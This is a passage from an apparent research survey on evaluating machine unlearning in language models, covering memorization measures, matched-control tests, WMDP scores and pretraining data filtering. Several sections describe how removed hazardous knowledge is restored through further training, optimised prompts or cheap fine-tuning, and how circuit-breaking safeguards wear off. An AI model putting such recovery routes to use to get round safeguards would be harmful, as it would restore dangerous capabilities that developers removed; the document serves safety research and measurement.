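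Closer cases need a more precise reference. Model C scored 82%, which is 24 points above the never-trained model. If the developer had only a smaller model that scored 45%, but could show that this score was at most 15 points too low, the true reference would be no higher than 60% and C would still fail. The same evidence would not be enough to judge model A, which scored 61%, because its excess could be anywhere from 1 to 16 points.

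The never-trained standard still works as a definition despite these problems. A developer can measure the differences between seeds and give both models the same reasoning time and tools, and forging matters mainly to those who judge a single set of weights. But the claim that a model is "as good as a never-trained model" is incomplete unless the developer says what counted as a copy of the forget set, how many models the comparison used, under what conditions they answered, and in which direction any stand-in is likely to err.

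A developer can supply all of this at modest cost for invented authors added during fine-tuning. For facts that a model learned from the open web, deciding what counts as a copy could matter more than choosing an unlearning method. The reference moved from about 40% to about 1% across the filters that Liu and colleagues compared, and neither figure is right until somebody decides what the model was supposed to forget.

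## Whether memory and inference can be told apart by measurement

Even with an agreed reference model, a developer may not know where an answer came from. When an unlearned model names Lena's mother, the name may come from memory of a deleted document or from inference. The answer is the same either way, so a measurement has to rely on something else, usually a comparison with a case in which memory is impossible.

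### Success with and without the training example

The memorization score described earlier, which Triantafillou and colleagues take from a 2020 paper by Feldman, is a model's chance of success when trained with an example minus its chance when trained without it. Estimating these chances requires training many models with the example and many without it. Suppose 95% of the models trained on everything name Lena's mother correctly, and 20% of those trained without the document that names her do. The score is then 0.75. If the document never makes a model worse at this question, about a fifth of the correct answers in the first group would have occurred anyway, but the score doesn't identify which ones.

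The measured effect of leaving out a document can also be close to zero for a fact that the model has memorized. If one deleted document says that Mara is Lena's mother and another says that Lena is Mara's daughter, leaving out either one changes little, because the model learns the fact from the other. The developer has to leave out both to see the effect. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a companion measure, cross-influence, of how much training on one example changes a model's success on another.

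Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter measure, contextual memorization, in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*. They imagine a German speaker and an English speaker who both memorize a German paragraph. The German speaker can predict many of the words from grammar and meaning, so she relies less on memory to recite it.

A model's loss on a string of text measures how badly it predicts that string. The experiment compares a model trained on data that include the string with one trained on the same data without it. Both go through their data many times, and each pass is called an epoch. The second model's loss on the missing string falls at first, as it learns the general patterns of the language, then rises as it begins to memorize the other strings.

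The established measure, counterfactual memorization, compares the two models at the same epoch. Contextual memorization compares the first model with the best result the second one ever achieves. If L(e) is the first model's loss on the string at epoch e, and L* is the second model's lowest loss at any epoch, the score is

(L* − L(e)) ÷ L*,

and memorization begins when L(e) drops below L*.

Suppose that at epoch 5 the loss on the string is 0.9 for the model trained with it and 1.0 for the model trained without it, and that the second model reaches its lowest loss, L* = 0.8, at epoch 8. At epoch 5 the string already counts as memorized on the counterfactual measure, with a score of 0.1. It doesn't count on the contextual measure, because the second model's loss soon falls below 0.9 without training on the string. By epoch 20 the losses are 0.2 and 1.2, so the counterfactual score is 0.83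 and the contextual score is 0.75. The contextual score can never exceed the counterfactual score, because L* is never higher than the second model's current loss.

The counterfactual measure is better for someone who wants no sign that her record was in the training data, because any difference between the two models could reveal it. The contextual measure fits the dispute about inference better, because it doesn't count as memory anything the model could have learned from other data. In the family example, suppose the never-trained model had reached 64% at some point in training before ending at 58%. Model C's excess would then be 18 points instead of 24, and model A, at 61%, would have no excess.

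Ghosh and colleagues also compared both measures with a fixed threshold, under which a string counts as memorized once the model's loss on it drops below 0.2. They trained Mistral-7B on an artificial language and tracked a common string, a less common one and a rare one. Under the fixed threshold, the common string counted as memorized first, at epoch 6, and the others at epochs 10 and 12. The other two measures gave the reverse order. A common string shares more of its patterns with the rest of the language, so a model can learn most of it from other strings.

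The same thing is likely to happen with facts. If a test counts every correct answer as a failure, it will most readily flag the facts that the remaining data support best, which are also the easiest to infer.

Retraining a model for every string takes a lot of compute, so Ghosh and colleagues use a stand-in, an unseen string that is equally common in the language. They found that this introduced little error.

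### The test against matched controls

The statistical test that Cooper and colleagues use on real text has four steps.

1. The tester chooses candidates, which are passages the model may have memorized, and N controls, which are passages it certainly never saw. Both come from the same kind of source and have the same length and format.
2. The tester gives the model the opening of each passage and calculates the probability that the model will continue it exactly as the original does. This probability is the passage's score.
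3. For each candidate, the tester counts the controls that score at least as high, adds one, and divides by N + 1. The result is the candidate's p-value.
4. The tester claims that the model has memorized a candidate only if its p-value is no higher than a false-positive rate α, chosen in advance.

With 199 controls and α set to 5%, a candidate has to score higher than the tenth-highest control. If three controls score at least as high as the candidate, its p-value is 4/200, or 2%, and the tester can claim memorization. This method, called a conformal test, has a false-positive rate of at most 5%. If the candidate were another unseen passage of the same kind as the controls, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so it would land in the top ten 5% of the time. The smallest false-positive rate that 199 controls allow is 1/200, or 0.5%, so a stricter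 test needs more controls.

The guarantee covers one candidate at a time, so a tester who runs the 5% test on 200 passages the model has not memorized should expect about ten false claims of memorization.

The controls also guard against prompts that would draw out a sentence even from a model that had never seen it. A model asked to repeat a sentence, for example, will do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data. The controls then score as high as the candidates, so the test gives no evidence of memorisation. The same problem arises with prompts that an algorithm has optimised to produce a particular sentence. Cooper and colleagues used such a prompt to make Llama 2 13B produce a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They could also make it produce a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson from the 2026 NBA Finals, which took place long after the model's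 training had ended.

The main experiment used OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public. The candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, and the controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and had to produce the next 10 or 50 exactly.

| Length of continuation | Reproduced from training text | False-positive floor set by the controls |
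|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At 10 tokens, the floor is about 24% of the rate for training text. Without controls, a researcher would have attributed all 7.54% to memory. At 50 tokens, the floor comes from a single control, and even that one contained text from the training data. A long exact match is therefore strong evidence of memory, but a short one often isn't.

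A higher match rate does not mean more evidence of memory. Using exact probabilities and allowing a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, Cooper and colleagues attributed 2.64% of 50-token continuations to memorization, but only 1.06% of 10-token ones. Short continuations are so often predictable that the model must give one a probability close to 1 before it counts as memorized.

If a passage does not pass the test, that is no evidence that the model has forgotten it, because the model may still hold the passage in a form that this prompt and this score do not reveal. Many unlearning methods work by making the model less likely to produce the deleted text, which can push the score below the threshold and leave the underlying trace in place. A developer can therefore use the test to show that an unlearning attempt failed, but not that it succeeded.

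Even when the test detects memory, users may be unable to extract it. Cooper and colleagues compared whole books with later books by the same authors. Llama 3.1 70B gave the passages that make up 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than any passage in the matched book. But sampling the model up to 100,000 times per passage would reliably produce only 12.3% of the book. On the view that only the removed data's influence counts, the rest of that 68.5% is still residual memorization, though someone worried only about disclosure might reasonably ignore it.

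### From long passages to short facts

Most facts have short answers. The name "Mara" may be a single token, and a four-option question requires only a letter. If the tester scores four-option answers only as right or wrong, blind guessing gets a quarter of the controls right, so a single correct answer can't count as evidence of memory at a false-positive rate of 5%.

Measuring the probability that the model gives to the right answer is better, but it does not solve the problem, because a model that has deduced who Lena's mother is may give that answer as high a probability as one that has memorized it.

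Controls are also harder to choose for facts than for passages of text. When a model reproduces a Wikipedia passage, the main explanation other than memory is that the wording was predictable, and an unseen passage of the same kind shows how predictable such wording is. When a model produces a fact, the other explanation is that it inferred the fact, so the control has to be a fact that the model never saw stated but whose premises it did see. This rules out families that are missing from the training data altogether.

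Cooper and colleagues accept that a close match is sometimes impossible. Arthur Conan Doyle will never write another Sherlock Holmes story, so the nearest controls are mysteries by other writers. A tester can still use them, but they support only the weaker claim that the model does better on Holmes than on mysteries in general.

A developer can create proper controls for invented facts before training. Suppose the developer writes documents about 400 pairs of siblings, with enough information to infer who each pair's mother is. For 200 pairs chosen at random, the developer also adds a document that names the mother. The other 200 pairs are the controls. Because the choice was random, the two sets should be equally easy to infer, so if the trained model scores 96% on the stated facts and 58% on the controls, the 38-point difference is the effect of the statements. If the model scores 61%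 on the deleted facts and 59% on the controls after unlearning, it shows no clear sign of memory. This comparison doesn't require training a second model.

This design can still underestimate the effect of the deleted documents if the model also learned from them how to reason about siblings. The larger limitation is that the random choice has to come before training, so nobody can use this design for real people whose facts are already in the training data.

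### Measuring what is left across many facts

Since a single short answer proves little, developers have to look at scores over many questions. One useful summary is the share of the original model's advantage that remains after unlearning:

residual share = (unlearned score − reference score) ÷ (original score − reference score).

A share of zero means the unlearned model matches the reference, and 100% means unlearning has not changed the score. The original model scored 96% in the family example, which gives the following results.

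| Unlearned model | Score | Residual share, never-trained reference (58%) | Residual share, filtered reference (31%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 8% | 46% |
| B | 27% | −82% | −6% |
| C | 82% | 63% | 78% |

For the same model A, the share is 8% (3 ÷ 38) when the reference is a never-trained model and 46% (30 ÷ 65) when it is a filtered model. The second figure is higher because a filtered model knows nothing about the families and cannot make the deductions, so most of A's 46% could be legitimate inference. The share can be read as an estimate of leftover memory only when the reference is a never-trained model.

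Even then, the residual share is a net figure, so opposite errors can cancel. If an unlearning method destroys 30 deductions that a never-trained model would make and leaves 30 memorized answers in place, the share is zero. Comparing the unlearned model with several retrained models, question by question, would reveal some of these errors. The share is also unstable when the original and reference models have similar scores, as in the repeated Harry Potter test on newer base models, where the denominator was close to zero.

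The estimate is also subject to large sampling error. With 200 questions, the 95% confidence interval for Model A's 8% runs from about −16% to 32%, so the model may retain anywhere from none of the original model's memory to almost a third of it.

We can calculate how many questions the developer would need to do better. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true success rates of the two models. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, using a separate sample of questions for each model, the number of questions per model is about

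n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For rates of 58% and 63%, n is about 1,500. With 200 questions per model, the smallest excess the test would detect 80% of the time is about 13 points, so an unlearning method could leave about a third of the original model's 38-point advantage in place and often pass.

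Asking both models the same questions reduces the number needed, because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If the two models disagreed on a fifth of the questions, about 630 would be enough to detect a 5-point excess. But the developer in the example has only 200 deleted facts. Writing eight versions of each question would produce 1,600, but these would not be independent tests, because a model that answers one version correctly will usually answer the others correctly. If a person wants three facts about herself removed, that is far too few for this kind of statistical comparison.

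### Recovery after further training

Further training can bring out knowledge that an unlearned model still has but does not express. But it can also teach the model new things or repair its ability to reason about what it already knows.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that further training on loosely related text can be enough to restore deleted material. In one test, they removed several of the invented authors in *TOFU* from a model, then trained it on text that never mentioned certain book titles. Before this training, the model gave "Tensor Law" as the title of a book by Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti; afterwards, it gave the correct title, "Le Petit Sultan". The researchers recovered more than 70% of the missing titles when the unlearning had been light, but recovery was harder after heavier unlearning.

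They also gave the same further training to the base model, which had never learned about the authors. It produced none of the titles before or after the training. On a Harry Potter test, the overlap between the base model's continuations and the deleted text went from 0.145 to 0.141 on a scale of 0 to 1, so the further training had not taught the model that text either. These controls are good evidence that the recovered material was still in the unlearned models.

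The base model differs slightly from a never-trained model because it had not learned about the remaining authors either. This hardly matters for an arbitrary title like "Le Petit Sultan", which a model could not infer from knowledge about other authors, but it would matter for the name of Lena's mother, which a base model could not deduce without the documents about Ivo.

Hu and colleagues did not report such a control for hazardous knowledge. On the WMDP questions, an unlearned model scored about 25%, which is chance level. Further training on general public text about the subject raised its score to 48%, while training on nonsense text had no effect. The general text did not contain direct answers to the questions, but it was relevant to them, so a model that had never studied the subject might also have improved. The size of the increase suggests that some of the old knowledge remained,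 but determining how much would require knowing what a filtered model would have gained.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, show that this concern is justified. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the fictional *TOFU* authors and trained Phi-1.5, a model released before those authors were invented, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Its accuracy on the remaining questions improved significantly, although it had never seen the answers and the authors are all different people. If an unlearned model had improved in the same way, a tester could easily have concluded that it was recovering memorized facts.

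This seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' controls, which also used Phi-1.5 and the fictitious authors from *TOFU* but showed no improvement. The type of question probably explains the difference. Nobody can guess an exact book title from other books, but a model can learn how a question writer tends to phrase right and wrong options, or get better at answering multiple-choice questions in general.

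Feng and colleagues raise the same doubt about optimised prompts. In an earlier study, a 100-token prompt brought an unlearned model's accuracy on about 1,300 WMDP biology questions to nearly 55%. Specifying that many correct answers takes about 1,430 bits, at two bits each, and a prompt of that length can hold about 1,500, so in principle it could contain the answers. This shows only that the answers would fit, and the prompt may instead just remove whatever is suppressing the model's knowledge. In Feng and colleagues' own tests with an optimised prompt, accuracy also depended heavily on how they read the answers. It was 53.9% when they took the letter to which the model gave the highest probability, but 26.3% when they judged the answers it wrote out.

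Recovery after further training therefore shows a leftover trace only if the model ends with a higher score than a never-trained model given the same training. Suppose further training takes model B from 27% to 68% on the family questions and the never-trained model from 58% to 66%. B gained 41 points and the never-trained model only 8, but this difference in gains is not good evidence of hidden memory, because B's unlearning had also blocked its deductions and the training may have unblocked them. The two final scores are too close to tell apart. If B had instead reached 85%, the 19-point difference in final scores would be hard to explain without memory.

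Deeb and Roger largely avoid this difficulty by choosing facts that cannot be guessed from one another. When a model can infer the facts, telling memory from inference requires training the reference model in the same way.

If further training does not bring back deleted information, the result is inconclusive. Hu and colleagues taught a model lists of names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", removed the lists, and trained the model further on text that contained only the first name of the pair. When the pair had appeared seven times in the original data, the model produced it in every test. When it had appeared three times, the model produced it in 23% of tests, and when it had appeared once, in none. We would expect recovery from memory to increase with repetition, but not recovery by inference, because repeating a deleted statement does not change the premises in the retained data.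 But the original model had memorized its training lists exactly, so it had also learned the pair that appeared only once. Its failure to return may mean that unlearning removed it, or that this amount of further training was not enough to bring it back.

### What other signals can show

Researchers have also looked for signs of memory in the probabilities a model gives to its answers. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, built a benchmark called SciUnlearn from scientific papers in the training data of the OLMo models. To test whether OLMo's answers about these papers came from memory or inference, they compared them with its answers to 97 questions from papers published in 2025, which are not in the training data. The average loss was 0.24 for the older papers and 3.88 for the new ones. The 20% of tokens in each answer that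 the model rated least likely had an average probability of 0.73 for the older papers and 0.47 for the new ones.

The gap is very large, but the two groups may differ in more than whether the model had seen them. The researchers tested the benchmark questions on OLMo and dropped claims for which it answered too few questions, which favours questions that are easy for the model. Unless they filtered the 2025 questions in the same way, part of the gap comes from this selection. A model could also answer some benchmark questions without having read the paper. For example, one question is what happens when a developer fine-tunes a multilingual model on English job titles only. Anyone who knows a little about fine-tuning could guess that the model improves in English and gets worse in other languages, which is the correct answer.

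In a second check, Paul and colleagues put the options of ten questions in every possible order. OLMo answered 94.6% of the 240 versions correctly before unlearning and 47.5% afterwards. This rules out a simple preference for one position, such as always choosing B. But a model that infers an answer can also find it in any position. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that neither check alone can separate memorization from every kind of generalization, but argue that together they show the benchmark measures knowledge from the training data. That is plausible for the benchmark as a whole, but the checks do not establish whether the model memorized or inferred any particular claim.

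Their main result does not depend on whether the model remembered the claims or inferred them. They wrote two differently worded sets of questions about the same claims and applied unlearning to only one. With one common method on the computer science papers, OLMo's rate of exactly correct answers fell from 94% to 58% on the questions used for unlearning, but only from 89% to 88% on the others. In either case, the model could still answer the reworded questions nearly as well as before.

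Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, measured how closely a fact is connected to other facts. They built networks of people, places and things mentioned together in the Harry Potter novels and in Wikipedia articles about United States senators. They gave each question an entanglement score, which is higher when the question names more items close to the central figures in the network. A central figure counts as 1, an item one step away as 0.85, an item two steps away as 0.72, and so on.

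Shah and colleagues tested four models with between 2.7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Before unlearning, the models answered more entangled questions correctly more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After the Who's Harry Potter method, the correlations were weaker but still positive, between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent combined with a penalty for changing other answers, they were negative, between −0.14 and −0.25. Shah and colleagues suggest that the Who's Harry Potter method mostly hides the answers, while gradient ascent damages the weights that connected facts share and so affects the most connected facts most.

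If they are right, entanglement could help a developer predict which facts a given method will leave behind, but it doesn't show how the model arrives at those facts. A well-connected fact usually appears in more documents, which makes it easier to memorize, and has more neighbours from which a model could infer it. Either would produce a positive correlation between entanglement and correct answers. The researchers also rewrote questions to name more items, and the rate of correct answers after the Who's Harry Potter method rose from 0.11 to 0.69. They take this as evidence that entanglement is a cause of recall, but a question that names more people and events also gives the model more to reason from. Asking a never-trained model the same questions would help, since any such correlation in that model could not come from memory of the deleted text.

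*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) takes a more theoretical approach. It draws on partial information decomposition, a branch of information theory that divides the information two sources give about the same thing into four parts: what only the first provides, what only the second provides, what both provide, and what emerges only when they are combined. For instance, two witnesses may both have seen a car's colour, only one may have seen its make, and each may have noted a different half of its number plate.

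In the family example, we want to know the name of Lena's mother, and the two sources could be the model's weights and the retained documents. Any information about the name that only the weights provide would have to come from the deleted documents, so it would be a clear sign of memory. This would work well for an arbitrary fact such as a phone number, if we could estimate the quantities in a large model.

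It would not work for the question about Lena's mother. The retained documents already imply the answer, so no model's weights can provide any further information, as with the extended version of Deeb and Roger's standard.

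## Setting a recovery threshold for hazardous knowledge

Someone planning an attack gets the same help from instructions a model memorized as from instructions it worked out. The recovery threshold for a dangerous subject should therefore depend on how much the model helps.

Dangerous knowledge overlaps with ordinary biology, chemistry and computing, so any model that has learned some science will answer some of the test questions correctly. Before counting correct answers as unlearning failures, a developer needs to know how many to expect from a model that never learned the dangerous part.

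### The WMDP test and its 25% target

Most researchers measure hazardous knowledge with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of four-option questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity that Li and colleagues released in March 2024. The questions test knowledge that is close to dangerous work but harmless in itself, and *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues removed operationally sensitive information before the release. A high score is therefore only indirect evidence that a model knows something dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) adds that the biology questions test facts, whereas causing harm may also require other abilities, such as interpreting images or using tools.

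Researchers usually aim for a score at chance level, 25%. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports a method that lowered a small model's score on the cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than a point. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) compares methods by the share of above-chance accuracy they remove, which is 100% minus the residual share with chance level as the reference. By this measure, the first paper's method removed 92% of the model's above-chance accuracy on the cybersecurity questions. The measure assumes that a model with no hazardous knowledge would have to guess blindly, which is wrong for the biology questions.

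### What a model can score without the knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. They also showed three language models each question's four options without the question itself. The models scored 55%, 51% and 50%, and all three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. Independent random guessing would lead us to expect about 20. The developers of one of the models report that its knowledge ends in December 2023, before the release of WMDP, so it is unlikely to have memorized the test.

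A score of 25% on the full set of biology questions would therefore be 21 points lower than someone would get by picking the longest answer without reading the question. A model that scores this low has probably lost more than its hazardous knowledge.

To reduce the effect of such clues, O'Brien and colleagues made two smaller tests. The first drops the 405 questions that all three models answered from the options alone, leaving 868. The second has 1,076 questions and hides the options from the model. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, adjust for length, and count the most probable one as its answer.

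Even with better questions, a model can use ordinary science to improve its guesses. A model that understands how immune systems work in general may rule out two of the four options on a question about a dangerous virus. To measure how much this raises scores, researchers need a model that learned ordinary science but not the hazardous subject.

### Models that never learned the subject

Of the models anyone has measured, a filtered model comes closest to one never trained on the hazardous knowledge. It corresponds to the reference that Triantafillou and colleagues use when a developer wants to remove a whole subject rather than just a list of documents.

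O'Brien and colleagues trained several such models from scratch, along with an unfiltered one for comparison. Each has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which included more scientific and instructional text. To build the filter, the researchers had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology, then check that each term was relevant. The resulting blocklist had 6,178 terms. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.4% of the documents in the first stage of training and 9.4% in the second. The weak filter was the same in the first stage, but in the second it passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which restored about half of them.

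The table shows the models' scores on the biology questions. Chance level is 25% in every row.

| Questions | Unfiltered model | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 questions with shortcuts | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The 868 questions without shortcuts | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

Filtering did little damage to other abilities. On four tests of general knowledge and language understanding, the unfiltered model averaged 56.1% and the strongly filtered model averaged 55.5%.

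When the options were hidden, the strongly filtered model did no better than guessing, so chance level is a reasonable floor for that test. But on the questions without shortcuts, it scored almost ten points above chance. With 868 questions, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the gap is not luck. Never training on the subject therefore removed only 47% of the unfiltered model's above-chance accuracy, and a developer who requires 100% removal is asking for more than twice that reduction.

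The model may have gained the extra ten points by reasoning from ordinary biology. The answer options may also still contain clues, since the researchers removed only the questions that all three models answered correctly from the options alone. Or the filter may have missed some hazardous text. The blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents in the researchers' own test data, but the web is more varied than that data. Only reasoning from ordinary biology is the kind of inference in dispute, and the scores do not show how much it contributed.

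Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests does not explain the filtered models' lower scores. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 additional multiple-choice documents, which they had screened with the blocklist. Both models improved by about two points on the questions without shortcuts, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points.

The filtered model can also have learned too little to serve as a fair reference. In the test data, only about half of the documents that the blocklist flagged were hazardous, and the list includes ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics". The strongly filtered model therefore missed some harmless biology that more precise filtering would have kept. This biases its score downward as a reference, while any hazardous text that got through biases it upward. O'Brien and colleagues chose to filter too much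 rather than too little, which is sensible for safety but less so for measuring what a model can legitimately infer.

### Further training and information in the prompt

Two models can have the same score but differ in how easily someone could restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text. Circuit breaking lowered the score on the multiple-choice questions without shortcuts further than filtering did. But its effect soon disappeared when the researchers trained the model on harmless Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

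The filtered models also resisted deliberate retraining on hazardous biology for much longer, up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of earlier safeguards. Rosati and colleagues dispute that this gap measures missing knowledge, because they could close or reverse it without changing what either model knew.

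Filtering did not stop a model from using information that someone else supplied. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers, designed to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at this, but no defence withstood every attack in the study. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists this weakness of filtering as one reason not to rely on it alone.

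O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the information for the model, a person could use the same tool directly, so the model probably adds little. This is convincing for their own questions, which anyone with the abstract can answer. It is less convincing for a task that requires finding twenty papers, noticing which ones conflict and combining the rest, because the model would contribute the reasoning, which filtering hardly affects.

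### Filtering studies from 2026

*Deep Ignorance* covers only one size of model. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases. Models can learn from very short passages. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early language model that picked up some basic French from short quotations in English web pages.

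The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. With the finer method, the 1.8-billion-parameter model was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, it was no better than one trained with about one-thirtieth. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models. Even the largest models in the study are small, though, and the researchers found that smaller ones did too badly on such exams for filtering to make a measurable difference. A weak model's chance-level score is little evidence of what a stronger reasoner could infer from the same filtered data.

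Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, provide some evidence on this from models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed all viral proteins from the training data, then tested how well models of different sizes could predict the effects of mutations. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks the mutations exactly as the laboratory results do. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models and by 0.071 in the filtered models, or 36% as much (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). For other proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models improved almost equally.

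Larger models therefore lost more from filtering, yet the filtered models still improved as they grew, on a subject missing from their data. Part of the improvement may have come from non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, which this filter left in. These are equivalent to the near-duplicates that remained when Liu and colleagues deleted text. If the same pattern holds for hazardous knowledge in language models, a filtered model's score will rise with model size, and so will a threshold that depends on it.

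Maiwald and colleagues also found that filtering gave little protection against further training on the removed proteins. Even for the largest model, restoring the lost performance took no more than about $80 of computing time. In their experiments, the further training needed, as a share of the original training, rose with model size, but Rathi and Radford had found that it fell with size in language models. Nobody can yet confidently extrapolate the cost to much larger systems.

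A model can also need more training data to relearn a subject than a model that never saw it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At one billion parameters, the resulting model needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained only on filtered text did. A model that relearns slowly therefore does not necessarily behave like a never-trained one.

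The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because scientific facts are precise and appear in a small share of documents, whereas a model can produce toxic text without any precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering works best where a model cannot easily reconstruct the missing ability from what else it has learned.

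These newer studies strengthen the case for using filtered models as a reference but make filtering look less durable as a safeguard. None tested a filtered model nearly as capable as today's leading systems, where inference would matter most.

### Inferring what nobody wrote down

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, asked whether a language model could infer a fact that developers had removed from its training data if hints remained in many documents. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and Paris, which the documents called only "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from Paris, and the researchers altered the distances slightly so that the model could not match them with figures it had memorized.

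They did this for five hidden cities, with about 5,000 examples of each. When they asked which city the label stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time, without any distances in the prompt and without writing out its reasoning. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked to choose a typical food of the hidden city from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries, it gave the right answer an average probability of 57%.

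Another experiment required the model to combine far more evidence. The researchers fine-tuned models on individual flips from coins that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models were not very accurate when asked for a coin's bias, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave that figure a higher probability. The researchers could use these probabilities to identify the correct coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

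Putting up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt worked much worse than fine-tuning, so the models had probably made the inference during training. A developer's filter that judges one document at a time would have no reason to remove any of the examples, because no single distance or coin flip reveals the answer.

The hints in these experiments were unusually plentiful and consistent, and the hidden facts were simple. The models had trouble with more complicated mathematical functions. A dangerous procedure may depend on many details, some of which ordinary scientific writing may not even hint at. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to infer hidden facts in situations that mattered for safety.

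That judgement is over two years old and concerned much weaker models than today's. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks compared, although the two models differ in more than size. The researchers also did not let the models reason in writing, which would have given them another chance to combine what they know. Models can connect hints in this way, but we cannot tell from these results how much hazardous knowledge a strong filtered model could reconstruct.

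### Four possible thresholds

A developer could set the recovery threshold at chance level or at the score of a filtered model. Alternatively, the developer could ignore the score and limit how much the model helps someone beyond what they could find without it, or how easily someone could restore the knowledge. The table applies these four rules to the strongly filtered model in *Deep Ignorance*.

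| Threshold | Evidence | Verdict on the filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 34.7% without shortcuts, 24.4% with the options hidden | Fails the first test and passes the second |
| Parity with a filtered model | It is the reference | Passes by definition |
| Limit on added help | The study did not compare people with and without the model | Unknown |
| Cost of regaining the knowledge | Resisted further training on up to about 300 million tokens | Depends on whom the developer needs to stop |

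Using chance level as the threshold requires no second model. The threshold is also hard to dispute when a model without hazardous knowledge could only guess at the answers. But if ordinary science helps with the test, the developer can reach the chance score of 25% only by damaging the model's knowledge of that science or by making the model answer badly on purpose. The resulting model may be safer, but its score will exaggerate how much knowledge the method has removed.

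Parity with a filtered model corrects for this. It is the best of the four thresholds for judging an unlearning method, since a method can hardly do better than a model that never learned the subject. But it does not limit the danger, because if a filtered model can infer a harmful procedure, an unlearned model that infers it equally well also passes. The threshold will also change with the filter, since one developer may leave in documents that another removes.

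A limit on added help comes closest to the developer's aim. We can write it as

added help = success rate with the model and the internet − success rate with the internet alone.

To measure how much a model helps, researchers would give two groups of people the same harmless task, which requires skills similar to those needed for the hazardous one, and let only one group use the model. If 30% succeed with the internet alone and 40% succeed when they also have the model, the model adds 10 percentage points, however it arrived at its advice. Measuring help this way makes inference more important, because a conclusion that the model draws from scattered sources could replace weeks of expert work, while a memorized fact that also appears in a textbook may save the user only a few minutes. The never-trained standard would allow help from such conclusions because they do not come from the removed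 data.

The main difficulty is measurement. By the sample-size formula used earlier for the family questions, detecting a difference between 30% and 40% with the usual reliability takes about 350 people in each group. The result also applies only to the model and kind of user tested, so a later model would need a new trial. Researchers also have to decide what the comparison group may use. If it may use every other public model, each new release may seem to add little even as the total help available keeps growing.

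The difficulty of regaining the knowledge matters most when people can download the weights, since they can then train the model further themselves. For the models in *Deep Ignorance*, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the person already has suitable training text. O'Brien and colleagues think the text may be the main obstacle. They note that Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and questions, and that truly dangerous material would take more expertise to collect. But someone with a particular goal might not need such a large collection, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that the relationship between effort and results is poorly understood. A recovery threshold should therefore include data and expertise as well as computing, although the first two are hard to price.

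Under this rule, residual memorization matters again, because leftover traces can make the knowledge easier to restore. If the model can already infer a fact and will give it when asked, recovering that fact takes practically no effort.

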